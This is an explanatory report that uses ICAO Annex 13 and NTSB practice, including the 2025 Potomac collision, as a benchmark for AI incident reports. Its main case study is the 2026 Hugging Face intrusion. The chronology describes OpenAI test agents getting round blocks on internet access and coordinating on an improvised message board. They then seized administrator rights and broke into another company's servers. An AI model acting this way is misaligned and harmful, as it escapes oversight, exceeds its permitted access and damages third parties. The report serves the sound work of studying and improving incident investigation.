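# Aviation accident reports as a benchmark for AI incident reports: ICAO Annex 13, the NTSB and frontier AI post-mortems

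## What an aviation accident report contains and what it is for

After an aircraft accident, a public authority investigates and publishes a report that explains what happened, how and why, and recommends ways to prevent similar accidents. The 193 member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, share a standard for these investigations, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention). In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates aircraft and other transport accidents but cannot make safety rules.

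Aviation accident reports have a settled form that has been revised over seventy-five years. This makes them a useful benchmark for the much newer post-mortems that artificial intelligence (AI) companies write about failures in their own products or systems. This report is mainly concerned with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

### Where Annex 13 comes from

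Article 26 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires a state to hold an inquiry when certain accidents happen on its territory, including those that cause death or serious injury, and to follow ICAO's procedure as far as its own laws permit. ICAO's governing council adopted that procedure on 11 April 1951 as Annex 13, titled "Aircraft Accident Inquiry". The annex built on recommendations that a specialist division had drawn up in 1946 and 1947.

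Some features that now seem basic were added much later. The amendment history in ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), the tenth edition of the annex, first mentions the objective of an investigation in its entry for 1975. Rules for notifying and investigating serious incidents followed in 1994, and the council was still revising the provision on making final reports public in 2010. The thirteenth edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), replaced all earlier ones on 28 November 2024 and is now in force. The council has since adopted another amendment, which takes effect in 2028.

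Annex 13 contains standards and recommended practices. A standard is a specification that ICAO considers necessary to apply uniformly for the safety or regularity of international air navigation. States undertake to conform to standards and must notify ICAO of any difference if they cannot. A recommended practice is one that ICAO considers desirable, and states undertake only to try to follow it. Standards use the verb "shall" and recommended practices use "should". The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes standards as binding, subject to notified differences, and recommended practices as advisory. It puts the number of such provisions across all nineteen annexes at about 12,000.

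When the council adopted the annex in 1951, it accepted that states could deviate from any of its provisions, even the standards, apart from a few duties that the convention itself imposes. Those duties are to hold the inquiry, let the country where the aircraft is registered send observers, and give that country the report. ICAO normally takes no part in an investigation, even a poor one, unless the responsible state asks for help, according to its public guide, *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

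### Objective and definitions

Under the 2010 text of Annex 13, the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. ICAO's guidance suggests that authorities print a statement to this effect at the front of each report.

This purpose explains why accident reports include some material that a court would have little use for. A finding, for example, is a numbered statement of what the investigation established, and it may concern something that played no part in the accident. Investigators include such findings because a hazard discovered by chance in one inquiry could cause the next accident.

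The annex sorts events into accidents, serious incidents and incidents, and the definitions are more exact than everyday usage. For a crewed aircraft, ICAO limits the term "accident" to the period between the moment anyone boards with the intention of flight and the moment everyone has left. Within that period, an event counts as an accident in any of these cases:

- Someone dies or suffers a serious injury from being in the aircraft, touching any part of it or standing in its jet blast.
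- The aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally need major repair.
- The aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

An injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury. A broken arm also qualifies, but a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose does not. Damage confined to one engine does not count as an accident, and neither does a passenger's death from natural causes.

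An incident is any occurrence other than an accident in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. A note to the definition adds that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result. A near miss between two airliners may involve the same chain of errors as a collision, and investigating it can do as much to prevent future accidents.

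The state where the event occurred is responsible for investigating it, but may delegate the task to another state or a regional body. The state where the aircraft is registered, the state where its operator is based, and the states that oversee its design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative to take part.

### The Washington collision

A recent American case shows the process from the first days to the final vote. At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, over the Potomac River about half a mile southeast of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The NTSB noted in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the announcement of its conclusions,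 that it was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

The investigation took a year. On 11 March 2025, less than six weeks after the collision, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route near the airport. That summer it held an investigative hearing that lasted 33 hours over three days. The public docket, the file of evidence behind the report, came to more than 19,000 pages. On 27 January 2026 the board approved 74 findings, 50 safety recommendations and a probable cause that included factors well beyond the actions of the people on duty that night.

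Thirty-three of the recommendations went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control, and eight went to the Army. The other nine went to two offices of the Department of Transportation, a military aviation policy board and a technical standards body. Six months later, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) gave the number of findings as 75, but the report and the announcement of the vote both give 74.

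### The four parts of the final report

The final report is the public document that closes an investigation. Under Annex 13 it has four parts, which IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) sets out from the current edition:

- **Factual information** records what the investigators established about the event and its circumstances.
- **Analysis** works out what those facts mean for the conclusions and causes.
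- **Conclusions** list the findings and the causes or contributing factors, both immediate and systemic.
- **Safety recommendations** propose action to prevent further accidents, and this part also identifies safety measures that organisations have already taken.

The annex gives only the format. Investigators find the detail in ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (Doc 9756), whose four volumes cover organisation and planning, procedures and checklists, investigation, and reporting. Part IV (2020, amended in September 2024) covers the final report heading by heading, with specimen findings, writing conventions and advice on drafting recommendations. It also lists the introduction as a separate part of the report, containing the title, the identity of the investigating authority and a synopsis that should usually fit on one page.

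Much of the manual's advice is about separating facts from analysis. The factual part should be descriptive and include conflicting evidence. Its account of the flight should let a reader understand how the accident happened without going into why. Any discussion of what a fact means belongs in the analysis. One benefit is that readers who reject the investigators' reasoning can still rely on the facts and draw their own conclusions.

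The facts in a report form the basis for the analysis, and the analysis has to support the findings, causes and recommendations. If investigators have followed the manual, a reader can trace any recommendation back to the evidence.

The NTSB's final report on the Washington collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), contains 219 pages of factual information, 70 of analysis, ten of conclusions (including the probable cause) and eight of recommendations. Press coverage tends to concentrate on the conclusions and recommendations, although most of the work is in the factual information and analysis.

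Not every investigation needs a report this long, and the manual allows authorities to adapt the format to the circumstances. Many states have a short version for small investigations, limited to the history of the flight, the deficiencies investigators found, an analysis of the contributing factors and the related findings. Some use a form with narrative sections and check-boxes that can also serve as the investigator's checklist. Short reports need fewer resources and are published sooner.

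Before publication, the investigating state must send its draft to the other states that took part. It should also send it, through those states, to the operator and to the companies responsible for the aircraft's design and final assembly. The states have thirty days to comment and can extend that to sixty. The investigating state either adds the substance of a comment to the report or, if the commenting state wishes, appends the comment. Only comments on technical points that the two sides could not agree on can be appended. Manufacturers and airlines thus have a chance to correct errors, and the public may see technical disputes that were not resolved.

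### The NTSB and how it adopts a report

The NTSB dates back to the Air Commerce Act of 1926 and took its present name under the law President Lyndon Johnson signed to create the Department of Transportation. Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, as well as significant events on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines and in commercial space flight. It also hears appeals from pilots and mariners against enforcement action over their certificates. In 2025 it adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 new safety recommendations, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The recommendations are voluntary, and Jennifer Homendy wrote in a statement attached to the Washington report that they are "simply words on a page" until someone acts on them.

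Staff investigators write the draft report, but in a major case the board's members vote in public to adopt it. *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) explains the procedure at the Washington meeting. The meeting was subject to the Government in the Sunshine Act, a federal open-meetings law, and was the first time members and staff had met to discuss the draft. Staff presented the case in three blocks, and members questioned them after each one. The members then took up the findings, the probable cause, the recommendations and then the whole draft report, in that order.

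Members can also add their own views to the report. Homendy and a colleague, J. Todd Inman, each filed a concurring statement a week after the vote, and the published report includes both.

Public deliberation of this kind is an American addition. The ICAO manual says only that the final report is usually the report of the investigator-in-charge or of the investigating authority. American practice departs from the Annex 13 model in other ways too:

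- The NTSB's conclusions include a formal statement of "probable cause", meaning what most likely caused the accident. Annex 13 asks for causes, contributing factors or both, and has no such term.
- The Washington report opens with an executive summary under the headings "What Happened", "What We Found" and "What We Recommended". Its factual part adds headings to suit the case, such as one on helicopter routes and another on flight safety data.
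- The NTSB brings companies, unions and agencies into its investigations as "parties", so that it can draw on their expertise. The parties to the Washington investigation included the FAA, the Army, PSA Airlines and the controllers' and pilots' unions. Canada's transport safety board took part separately, as an accredited representative of the kind that Annex 13 provides for.

The headings are a matter of format, which the manual allows to be adapted. The single statement of probable cause matters more, because it affects how readers divide responsibility between the last error before an accident and the underlying conditions.

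### The timetable and how far states keep to it

Under Annex 13, a preliminary report is due within thirty days of the accident. It contains early factual data, and the investigating state may keep it confidential, although the current edition recommends publishing it within those thirty days if the event draws heightened public attention. The state should publish the final report as soon as possible, and within twelve months if it can. If it takes longer, the state must release an interim statement on each anniversary of the event, describing its progress and any safety issues that have come up.

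If the investigating state publishes neither a final report nor an interim statement within a reasonable time, another participating state can ask for consent to publish what it knows about the safety issues. If the investigating state does not reply within thirty days, the other state should publish after coordinating with the remaining participants.

The Washington investigation came close to these targets. The NTSB's investigation page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, dates the preliminary report to 11 March 2025, 41 days after the collision. Mark Searle, safety director of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, nevertheless counted it as meeting the thirty-day deadline. Both the page and Searle may be right, because the annex treats the preliminary report mainly as a message to other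 authorities, and the United States may have sent them its data before publishing anything. The board held its vote two days before the first anniversary of the collision. The full text, roughly 400 pages long, followed in February 2026, as Guisbond reported for the trade publication The Air Current.

Most published final reports miss the twelve-month target. The ICAO manual cites a worldwide review of 1,157 fatal accidents between 1990 and 2016 involving civil aircraft of more than 5,700 kilograms. Among the cases with a public final report, 25 per cent had it within one year, 65 per cent within two, 84 per cent within three and 94 per cent within four. The NTSB also has investigations that run beyond twelve months, and its annual report to Congress has an appendix for them.

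Some reports are delayed for good reasons. After an Air France airliner crashed in the South Atlantic in 2009, the search for the wreckage alone took nearly two years. The investigators published three preliminary reports before the final one in 2012.

The review's percentages leave out the many accidents that never led to a public report. In *Timely Accident Reports Strengthen Aviation Safety*, Searle (2025) wrote that 43 per cent of investigations into accidents from 2018 to 2023 had failed to publish a final report, including those into twelve accidents that killed 242 people. The newer figure in *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) is somewhat better, with 63 per cent of reports for 2019 to 2023 completed in line with Annex 13 and 37 per cent falling short.

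The two figures may not measure the same thing. The older one counts missing reports, while the newer one refers to Annex 13's requirements in general. *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*, from the Ugandan broadcaster UBC, describes the 63 per cent as reports completed on time. That seems unlikely if "on time" means within twelve months, because so few reports in ICAO's review came out that quickly. More probably, both figures count whether a final report exists at all. If so, the improvement could come from the change of period, from late reports arriving, or from both. Either way, completion rates vary widely by region. UBC gives 19 per cent for Africa and 81 per cent for the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

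States that fail to report often cite a lack of capacity or resources, and Searle suspects politics in some cases. He also suggests that improved safety has contributed. Accidents fell from one in about 269,000 flights in 2005 to one in 760,000 in 2025, and many states seem to have lost the ability to investigate the few that still happen. Without final reports to establish what kind of accident occurred, IATA has had to leave some accidents in a catch-all category, several of them for long periods, according to its safety report for 2025.

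Annex 13 is therefore a better guide to what states have agreed to produce than to what they reliably deliver. Holding AI companies to the text of the annex, while ignoring how states have followed it in practice, would make aviation look better than it is.

In some recent cases, including accidents with suspected links to deliberate attacks, states ended their safety investigations or handed them over entirely to other organisations, and the final report came late or not at all. On 27 March 2026 ICAO announced an amendment for such cases. It encourages states with a conflict of interest to delegate the investigation or invite outside observers, and makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence without delay. States have until 23 November 2028 to write the new provisions into national law.

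## The AI incident reports compared with it

No counterpart to Annex 13 sets out what an AI company's public incident report should contain. Each company decides whether to publish, in what form and how soon. Published reports range from a few lines about an outage to long accounts of agents that broke into another company's systems, and only the longest resemble an aviation report.

### What AI developers publish

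When a service such as ChatGPT stops responding, its developer posts an outage note on its status page, a public site that shows whether each service is working. The developer then adds short timestamped updates, usually running from "investigating" to "resolved". Customers can learn from these whether the service is working again, but rarely why it failed. Sometimes the company publishes an explanation later, as OpenAI did after an outage of more than four hours in December 2024.

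A post-mortem on model behaviour deals with a less visible failure. The service keeps running, but the model's answers get worse or change in a way the developer did not want. Examples are OpenAI's 2025 post-mortem on an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and Anthropic's April 2026 post-mortem on its programming tool Claude Code. The developer may first hear of such a problem from its users, and then has to work out when the change began, how many people it affected and what caused it.

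Reports on agents that acted against their developer's intent are newer. An agent is an AI model set up to take many steps and use software tools on its own. The main evidence is the transcript, a record of one agent's run that includes its actions and, if the developer kept it, its written reasoning. These incidents can last for days and reach other companies' systems, so several organisations may each hold part of the evidence. In that respect, they resemble aircraft accidents more than outages do.

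### The blameless post-mortem

These reports take their form from software engineering. In 2012 John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described the company's practice in an essay, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. He argued that engineers who expect punishment will hold back the details that others need to understand a failure. Etsy therefore asked its engineers to describe what they had done, seen, expected and assumed, and promised not to punish them for it.

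*Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, gives the best-known description of a post-mortem. It defines one as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps taken to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up actions to prevent it from happening again. The book's example also includes a timeline, an account of how staff detected the problem, an owner for each follow-up action, and a list of lessons that includes where the team got lucky. The book traces blameless culture to health care and avionics, so AI developers' post-mortems already draw partly on aviation.

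A software post-mortem differs from an accident report mostly because of who writes it and for whom. The team that runs the failed system usually writes it, and the first readers are colleagues. Follow-up actions go to people inside the company, whereas most aviation recommendations go to other organisations. No rule requires a post-mortem to separate facts from interpretation. Publication is optional, and a company that publishes can first remove whatever it prefers to keep internal.

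Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a short example, at fewer than 1,000 words. Its headings cover what happened, what the company did, what users should do, how staff analysed the intrusion and what it means for others. It names no employee, lists the repairs and includes an apology for any disruption.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets shared by other people and companies. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a small share ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

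The fullest chronology comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

- On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get round the block on its internet access and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in a shared internal software store, asking other agents for a file it needed. More agents found the notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board that OpenAI had not planned.
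- By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access at around this time.
- On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- Late on 4 July the volume of agent activity caused an outage of the store. Responders found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator-level control, and took the store offline. OpenAI then rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July.
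- On 8 July agents regained internet access and started a new message board. Two days later one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face that were already exposed on the internet.
- Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its data.
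- On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its responders to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face and learned that both companies were probably investigating the same event.
- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident.

The effect on Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. According to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company's investigators found that the agents had accessed five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test or a related one.

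Twenty-two days passed between the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

OpenAI's report mentions the alert of 27 June in its body but omits it from the table of key events at the end. The timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary post accompanying the report, also omits it. Someone who read only the timelines would not learn that staff had examined the agents' activity two weeks before the intrusion and let the test continue.

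### Three reports on one event

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, published first. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is dated 27 July and has four named authors. It describes itself as a technical companion to the 16 July disclosure and is meant to explain how the intrusion worked and how the company investigated it. Fortune (2026) reported that it was 23 pages long when printed and that OpenAI had contributed to it.

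Hugging Face's report covers a little under four and a half days, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. It reconstructs about 17,600 actions, mainly from agent logs recovered from an outside system that the agents had used as a base, and compares those logs with Hugging Face's own records. A companion page, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, replays the actions with live credentials and internal addresses removed. The replay has nine phases and two stages: the agents' route through other organisations' systems and the intrusion itself. Hugging Face could document in great detail what the agents did to it, but could only infer what they were trying to achieve.

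OpenAI's report appeared thirty days later, on 26 August. It has 37 pages plus a cover and names no individual authors. Its table of contents lists ten sections:

1. Introduction
2. OpenAI's evaluation environment
3. Relevant activity before the incident
4. The Hugging Face intrusion
5. Activity targeting OpenAI's own infrastructure
6. Initial response
7. Lessons for security
8. Lessons for alignment (making models act as their developers intend)
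9. Plan of action
10. Key technical events

The report's final table covers events from 20 April to 20 July, and its section on the response continues to the end of July. OpenAI says the report is meant to explain the background to the incident, the technical details, why existing safeguards failed to prevent it and what the company is doing about it. The company limits the report to technical lessons and says a separate review of how it responds to alignment incidents is still under way. Unlike an aviation final report, which closes the investigation, this one leaves part of it open.

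Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's. OpenAI's is almost all text and contains no code, while Hugging Face's includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. Forlini dates the Hugging Face report to 29 July, two days after the date on the report.

The third report came from outside both companies and was published on the same day as OpenAI's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises to form an independent understanding of how the models had behaved. Their report is 91 pages long by Forlini's count, more than the other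 two combined.

It has three parts. The authors begin with their main conclusions, go on to the investigation's process and limits, and end with preliminary answers to seven questions agreed with OpenAI:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were their key actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
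- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations in a post published on 28 July. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

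OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed date from 7 July or later, which is also the starting date Forlini gives. METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. This gave them a view of the agents' reasoning that Hugging Face did not have.

None of the three reports follows the four-part order of an aviation final report, though OpenAI's comes closest. Its sections on the test environment, the events and the response correspond to the factual information, its two "lessons" sections roughly to the analysis, and its plan of action to the safety recommendations. Its table of contents has no section for conclusions, where an aviation report would list its findings and causes. Hugging Face's report is mainly factual. METR and Redwood's is mainly analysis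 and puts its conclusions at the front, much as the NTSB does in an executive summary.

The three reports cover periods that overlap only in part, which limits how far one can check another. All three cover the intrusion. For the events of May, the alert of 27 June and the decision to continue testing, the public depends on OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood's period formally includes 27 June, but they saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt on 6 July, and OpenAI's handling of the event was outside their remit.

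Other organisations wrote about the incident. The Cloud Security Alliance released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July. It wrote the report for the people who run companies' security, and hundreds of them reviewed it.

### Speed compared with aviation's timetable

OpenAI published its full report 36 days after it disclosed the incident. Aviation deadlines run from the accident, and counted that way the report took 46 days from the start of the intrusion on 11 July. That is later than Annex 13's target for a preliminary report but earlier than its target for a final one. The NTSB took 41 days to publish its preliminary report on the Washington collision, so OpenAI published its main account at about the stage when the NTSB had released only early facts.

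Several partial accounts came before it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary and promised a technical report, but did not mention the events of May, the June alert or the July outage. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that executives at other AI firms were demanding more detail.

OpenAI updated its post on 28 and 29 July. One update clarified that the "pre-release model" in the original text was a research prototype that the company had never meant to release. On 5 August, OpenAI staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used the video of the talk to draw up a chronology, which begins on 7 May and has no entry for 27 June. The chronology let outsiders follow the early history about three weeks before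 the technical report appeared.

This sequence resembles aviation's preliminary report, interim statements and final report, although no rule required OpenAI to follow it. The investigations were fast partly because a software incident leaves no wreckage to recover and much of the evidence is already in digital logs. Investigators can also use AI to read that evidence. Hugging Face reported that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI supplied free, and judged that they could not have done the work in that time without AI.

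Another reason is that these reports skip Annex 13's formal round of comments on the draft, which alone could have taken most or all of the 36 days. Hugging Face and OpenAI exchanged information, and OpenAI commented on METR and Redwood's draft, but METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Readers have to compare the documents themselves to find the disagreements.

METR and Redwood's investigation also shows the risk of publishing too soon. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They had about 285 transcripts for the first two visits and around 1,300 after the third. Until the third visit, they also misread "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, as a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was part of an agent's name. If they had published after the second visit, less than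 three weeks earlier than they did, their report would have contained that mistake and drawn on less than a quarter of the transcripts.

### Six reports from 2025 and 2026

The table below compares the Hugging Face reports with two earlier post-mortems on model behaviour, one by OpenAI on flattery and one that Anthropic published in September 2025 on three infrastructure bugs. The six reports are a chosen sample, so they show the range of what developers and others have published but cannot be used to estimate how often AI incidents happen or how often companies report them. Nobody outside a company can assess an incident that it has not made public.

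| Author and report | Event | Length | Days from start of event to publication | Outside participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, post-mortem of May 2025 | An update made ChatGPT excessively flattering | Web post | 7 | No outside investigators |
| Anthropic, post-mortem of September 2025 | Three bugs made Claude's answers worse | Web post | 43 | No outside investigators |
| Hugging Face, disclosure of 16 July 2026 | Intrusion by agents of unknown origin | Under 1,000 words | 5 | Outside forensic specialists assisted the company |
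| Hugging Face, technical report of 27 July 2026 | The same intrusion, with OpenAI's agents identified | 23 printed pages | 16 | OpenAI contributed |
| OpenAI, technical report of 26 August 2026 | The intrusion, its background and the response | 37 pages | 46 | The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, and METR and Redwood's work informed the analysis |
| METR and Redwood Research, report of 26 August 2026 | The agents' behaviour, mainly from 7 to 13 July | 91 pages | 46 | Outsiders wrote it, using data from OpenAI |

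For the four Hugging Face reports, the count starts on 11 July, when the agents first broke into the company's systems. Counting from the first signs in May would add about two months.

The Hugging Face incident may be unusually well documented because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, told the public and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Events that stay inside one developer's systems, or do little damage elsewhere, may leave a much less detailed public record. OpenAI's update of 28 July used only part of one sentence to report that its models had also entered a few accounts with exposed credentials during other evaluations.

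## Factual information and the evidence behind it

The factual part of a final report draws no conclusions, and ICAO limits it to directly verified information that the rest of the report will need. The account should begin with the first significant event, which may occur long before take-off. ICAO also rules out words such as "appeared" and "presumed" in this part, because investigators should report only the evidence they found.

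### The standard headings

Annex 13's format puts the factual information under nineteen headings. The first is the history of the flight, a chronological account that usually covers the crew's briefing and planning as well as the flight itself. Short entries then cover injuries, damage to the aircraft and damage to anything else, such as buildings or the environment.

The entry on personnel gives each pilot's licences, experience on the aircraft type, hours flown in the last 24 hours, seven days and 90 days, and duty and rest in the 48 hours before the accident. It gives similar information about air traffic controllers and mechanics if their work was relevant. The entry on the aircraft covers its maintenance, fuel, load and known defects, and whether equipment such as the collision-warning system was working.

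The next headings cover the weather, navigation aids, communications, the aerodrome, the flight recorders, the wreckage, medical evidence, fire and survival aspects (including rescue and evacuation). "Tests and research" covers work done for the investigation, such as simulator sessions and computer modelling. "Organizational and management information" can cover any body that influenced the flight, from the airline to the regulator, including matters such as its safety culture and finances. The final two headings are for additional facts and for investigation techniques that others could reuse.

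In its entry on fire, ICAO treats how far the fire spread and how quickly the fire service arrived as facts. Working out where the fire started usually requires interpretation, so it belongs in the analysis.

Many details are required only when relevant, but investigators still fill in a heading when they have nothing to report. ICAO supplies model sentences, such as "There was no evidence of fire in flight or after the impact." If the aircraft carried no recorders because the rules did not require any, the report should state that. The report also includes a brief summary of the weather when it played no part in the accident.

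ICAO assumes that the reader is intelligent but uninformed, and will use the facts to test the report's conclusions. If a report concludes that the weather was not a factor, this reader needs enough weather data to confirm it. When a report omits a subject altogether, readers cannot tell whether the investigators checked it and found nothing or never checked it. Readers of AI post-mortems often face this problem because those reports have no fixed headings.

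### Counterparts in an AI incident

The table below pairs each heading with its closest equivalent in an incident involving AI agents. The last column shows what OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident contains about each.

| Annex 13 heading | Counterpart in an AI incident | What OpenAI's report contains |
|---|---|---|
| History of the flight | What the agents did and how staff responded, in order | A narrative and a table of timed events |
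| Injuries to persons | Harm to people, such as users | No statement |
| Damage to aircraft | Damage to the developer's own systems | A section on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Other damage | Harm to third parties' systems and data | Effects on Hugging Face, a user of an unnamed service and a customer of the cloud company Modal |
| Personnel information | Staff on duty, their experience, workload and decisions | Some decisions, but nothing on experience or workload |
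| Aircraft information | Model version and training stage, tools and permissions, safeguards switched on or off | Both models, the main one's training aims and the missing safeguards, but not the main model's exact version |
| Meteorological information | **No counterpart** | – |
| Aids to navigation (including radar data) | Monitoring that tracks agents and raises alerts | Three alerts and a general account of gaps in monitoring |
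| Communications | Instructions given to the agents, and messages between agents | A general description and one real message, but no prompt |
| Aerodrome information | The test or deployment environment | A section on the environment |
| Flight recorders | Transcripts and system logs, with any gaps | Little on which records exist or what is missing from them |
| Wreckage and impact information | The state of the affected systems afterwards | Changes that staff found and reversed |
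| Medical and pathological information | **No counterpart** | – |
| Fire | **No counterpart** | – |
| Survival aspects | Containment, warnings to victims and recovery | A section on the response |
| Tests and research | Later experiments on the models | Some results, without the name of the model tested |
| Organizational and management information | Safety policies, resources and oversight | A short note on oversight bodies, with a further review under way |
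| Additional information | Other facts that the analysis needs | The models' behaviour in earlier training |
| Useful or effective investigation techniques | Methods such as using AI to search transcripts | A mention of large-scale reviews, with little on method |

An AI developer could drop the three headings that have no counterpart. Some of the other pairings are only approximate. The "survival aspects" heading, for example, is about saving people, while containment after an AI incident may only protect computers and data.

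AI incidents also involve facts that the aviation headings do not cover, such as how a model was trained, because aircraft do not learn. They can also involve far more participants. METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the intrusion. No report could describe each of them the way an accident report describes two pilots.

### How complete OpenAI's account is

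OpenAI usefully describes the test environment. Each run had its own isolated workspace, but restrictions varied, and some runs had limited access to web content or software packages. The company describes the main model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and used by only a few staff.

Like aviation accident reports, the report also includes some statements that there was nothing to report. OpenAI states that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. It also found no evidence that one attempted attack on its own test systems had reached any other run.

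The table of events gives precise detail about the agents but little about people. Its 69 entries are timed to the minute, but only four clearly describe something OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI calls it a table of technical events, which may explain the choice, but an aviation accident report would include the controllers' actions alongside the crew's.

The body of the report contains more about staff. It records what responders found on 27 June and their advice to let the test continue, but not their reasons. It gives the date cyber testing resumed in July, but not who approved the restart or what that person knew. All three alerts it describes came on weekends (27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays). An aviation investigator would record how many people were on duty and how experienced they were, which readers need to know to judge whether staffing made any difference.

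Leaving out employees' names is consistent with aviation's standards. The amendment history in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the current edition, lists a provision adopted in 2010 to avoid disclosing the names of people involved in accidents. Investigators can describe a controller's training and hours without naming the controller.

Forlini criticised a different omission, the prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can use as they are or change. OpenAI did not disclose in its report which it did, and it did not respond when Forlini asked. METR and Redwood describe the instructions only in general terms. They found that the instructions limited each agent to one intended vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. An investigator needs the exact wording to judge whether an agent misread an instruction, ignored it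 or never received it.

Forlini also noted that the report has none of the striking messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at the Black Hat conference. The report does quote one real message, the request for a file from 12 May, but its longer example is hypothetical. OpenAI does not explain why its report, unlike Hugging Face's, contains no code. It may have wanted to avoid helping attackers.

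Only METR and Redwood quote the models directly. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI gave the same reason for withholding some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

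Aviation reports are selective too. They include a transcript of the cockpit voice recording, which has special legal protection, only where it is essential to understanding the accident. But the investigating authority makes that decision, based on relevance to safety. In the Hugging Face case, the company under investigation limited what was disclosed for commercial reasons.

Some of OpenAI's test results are hard to use because basic facts are missing. After the incident, the company measured how often a model would break into systems outside its task. It found the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products. One passage attributes this result to the ChatGPT setup and another to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Neither passage names the model tested, so readers cannot tell whether the result applies to the model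 that did most of the damage.

### Wreckage, recorders and the public docket

Under Annex 13, the state where an accident happened must take all reasonable measures to protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody for as long as the investigation needs it. In the United States, the operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody of them. Before then, people may move wreckage only to free someone injured or trapped, to prevent further damage or to protect the public.

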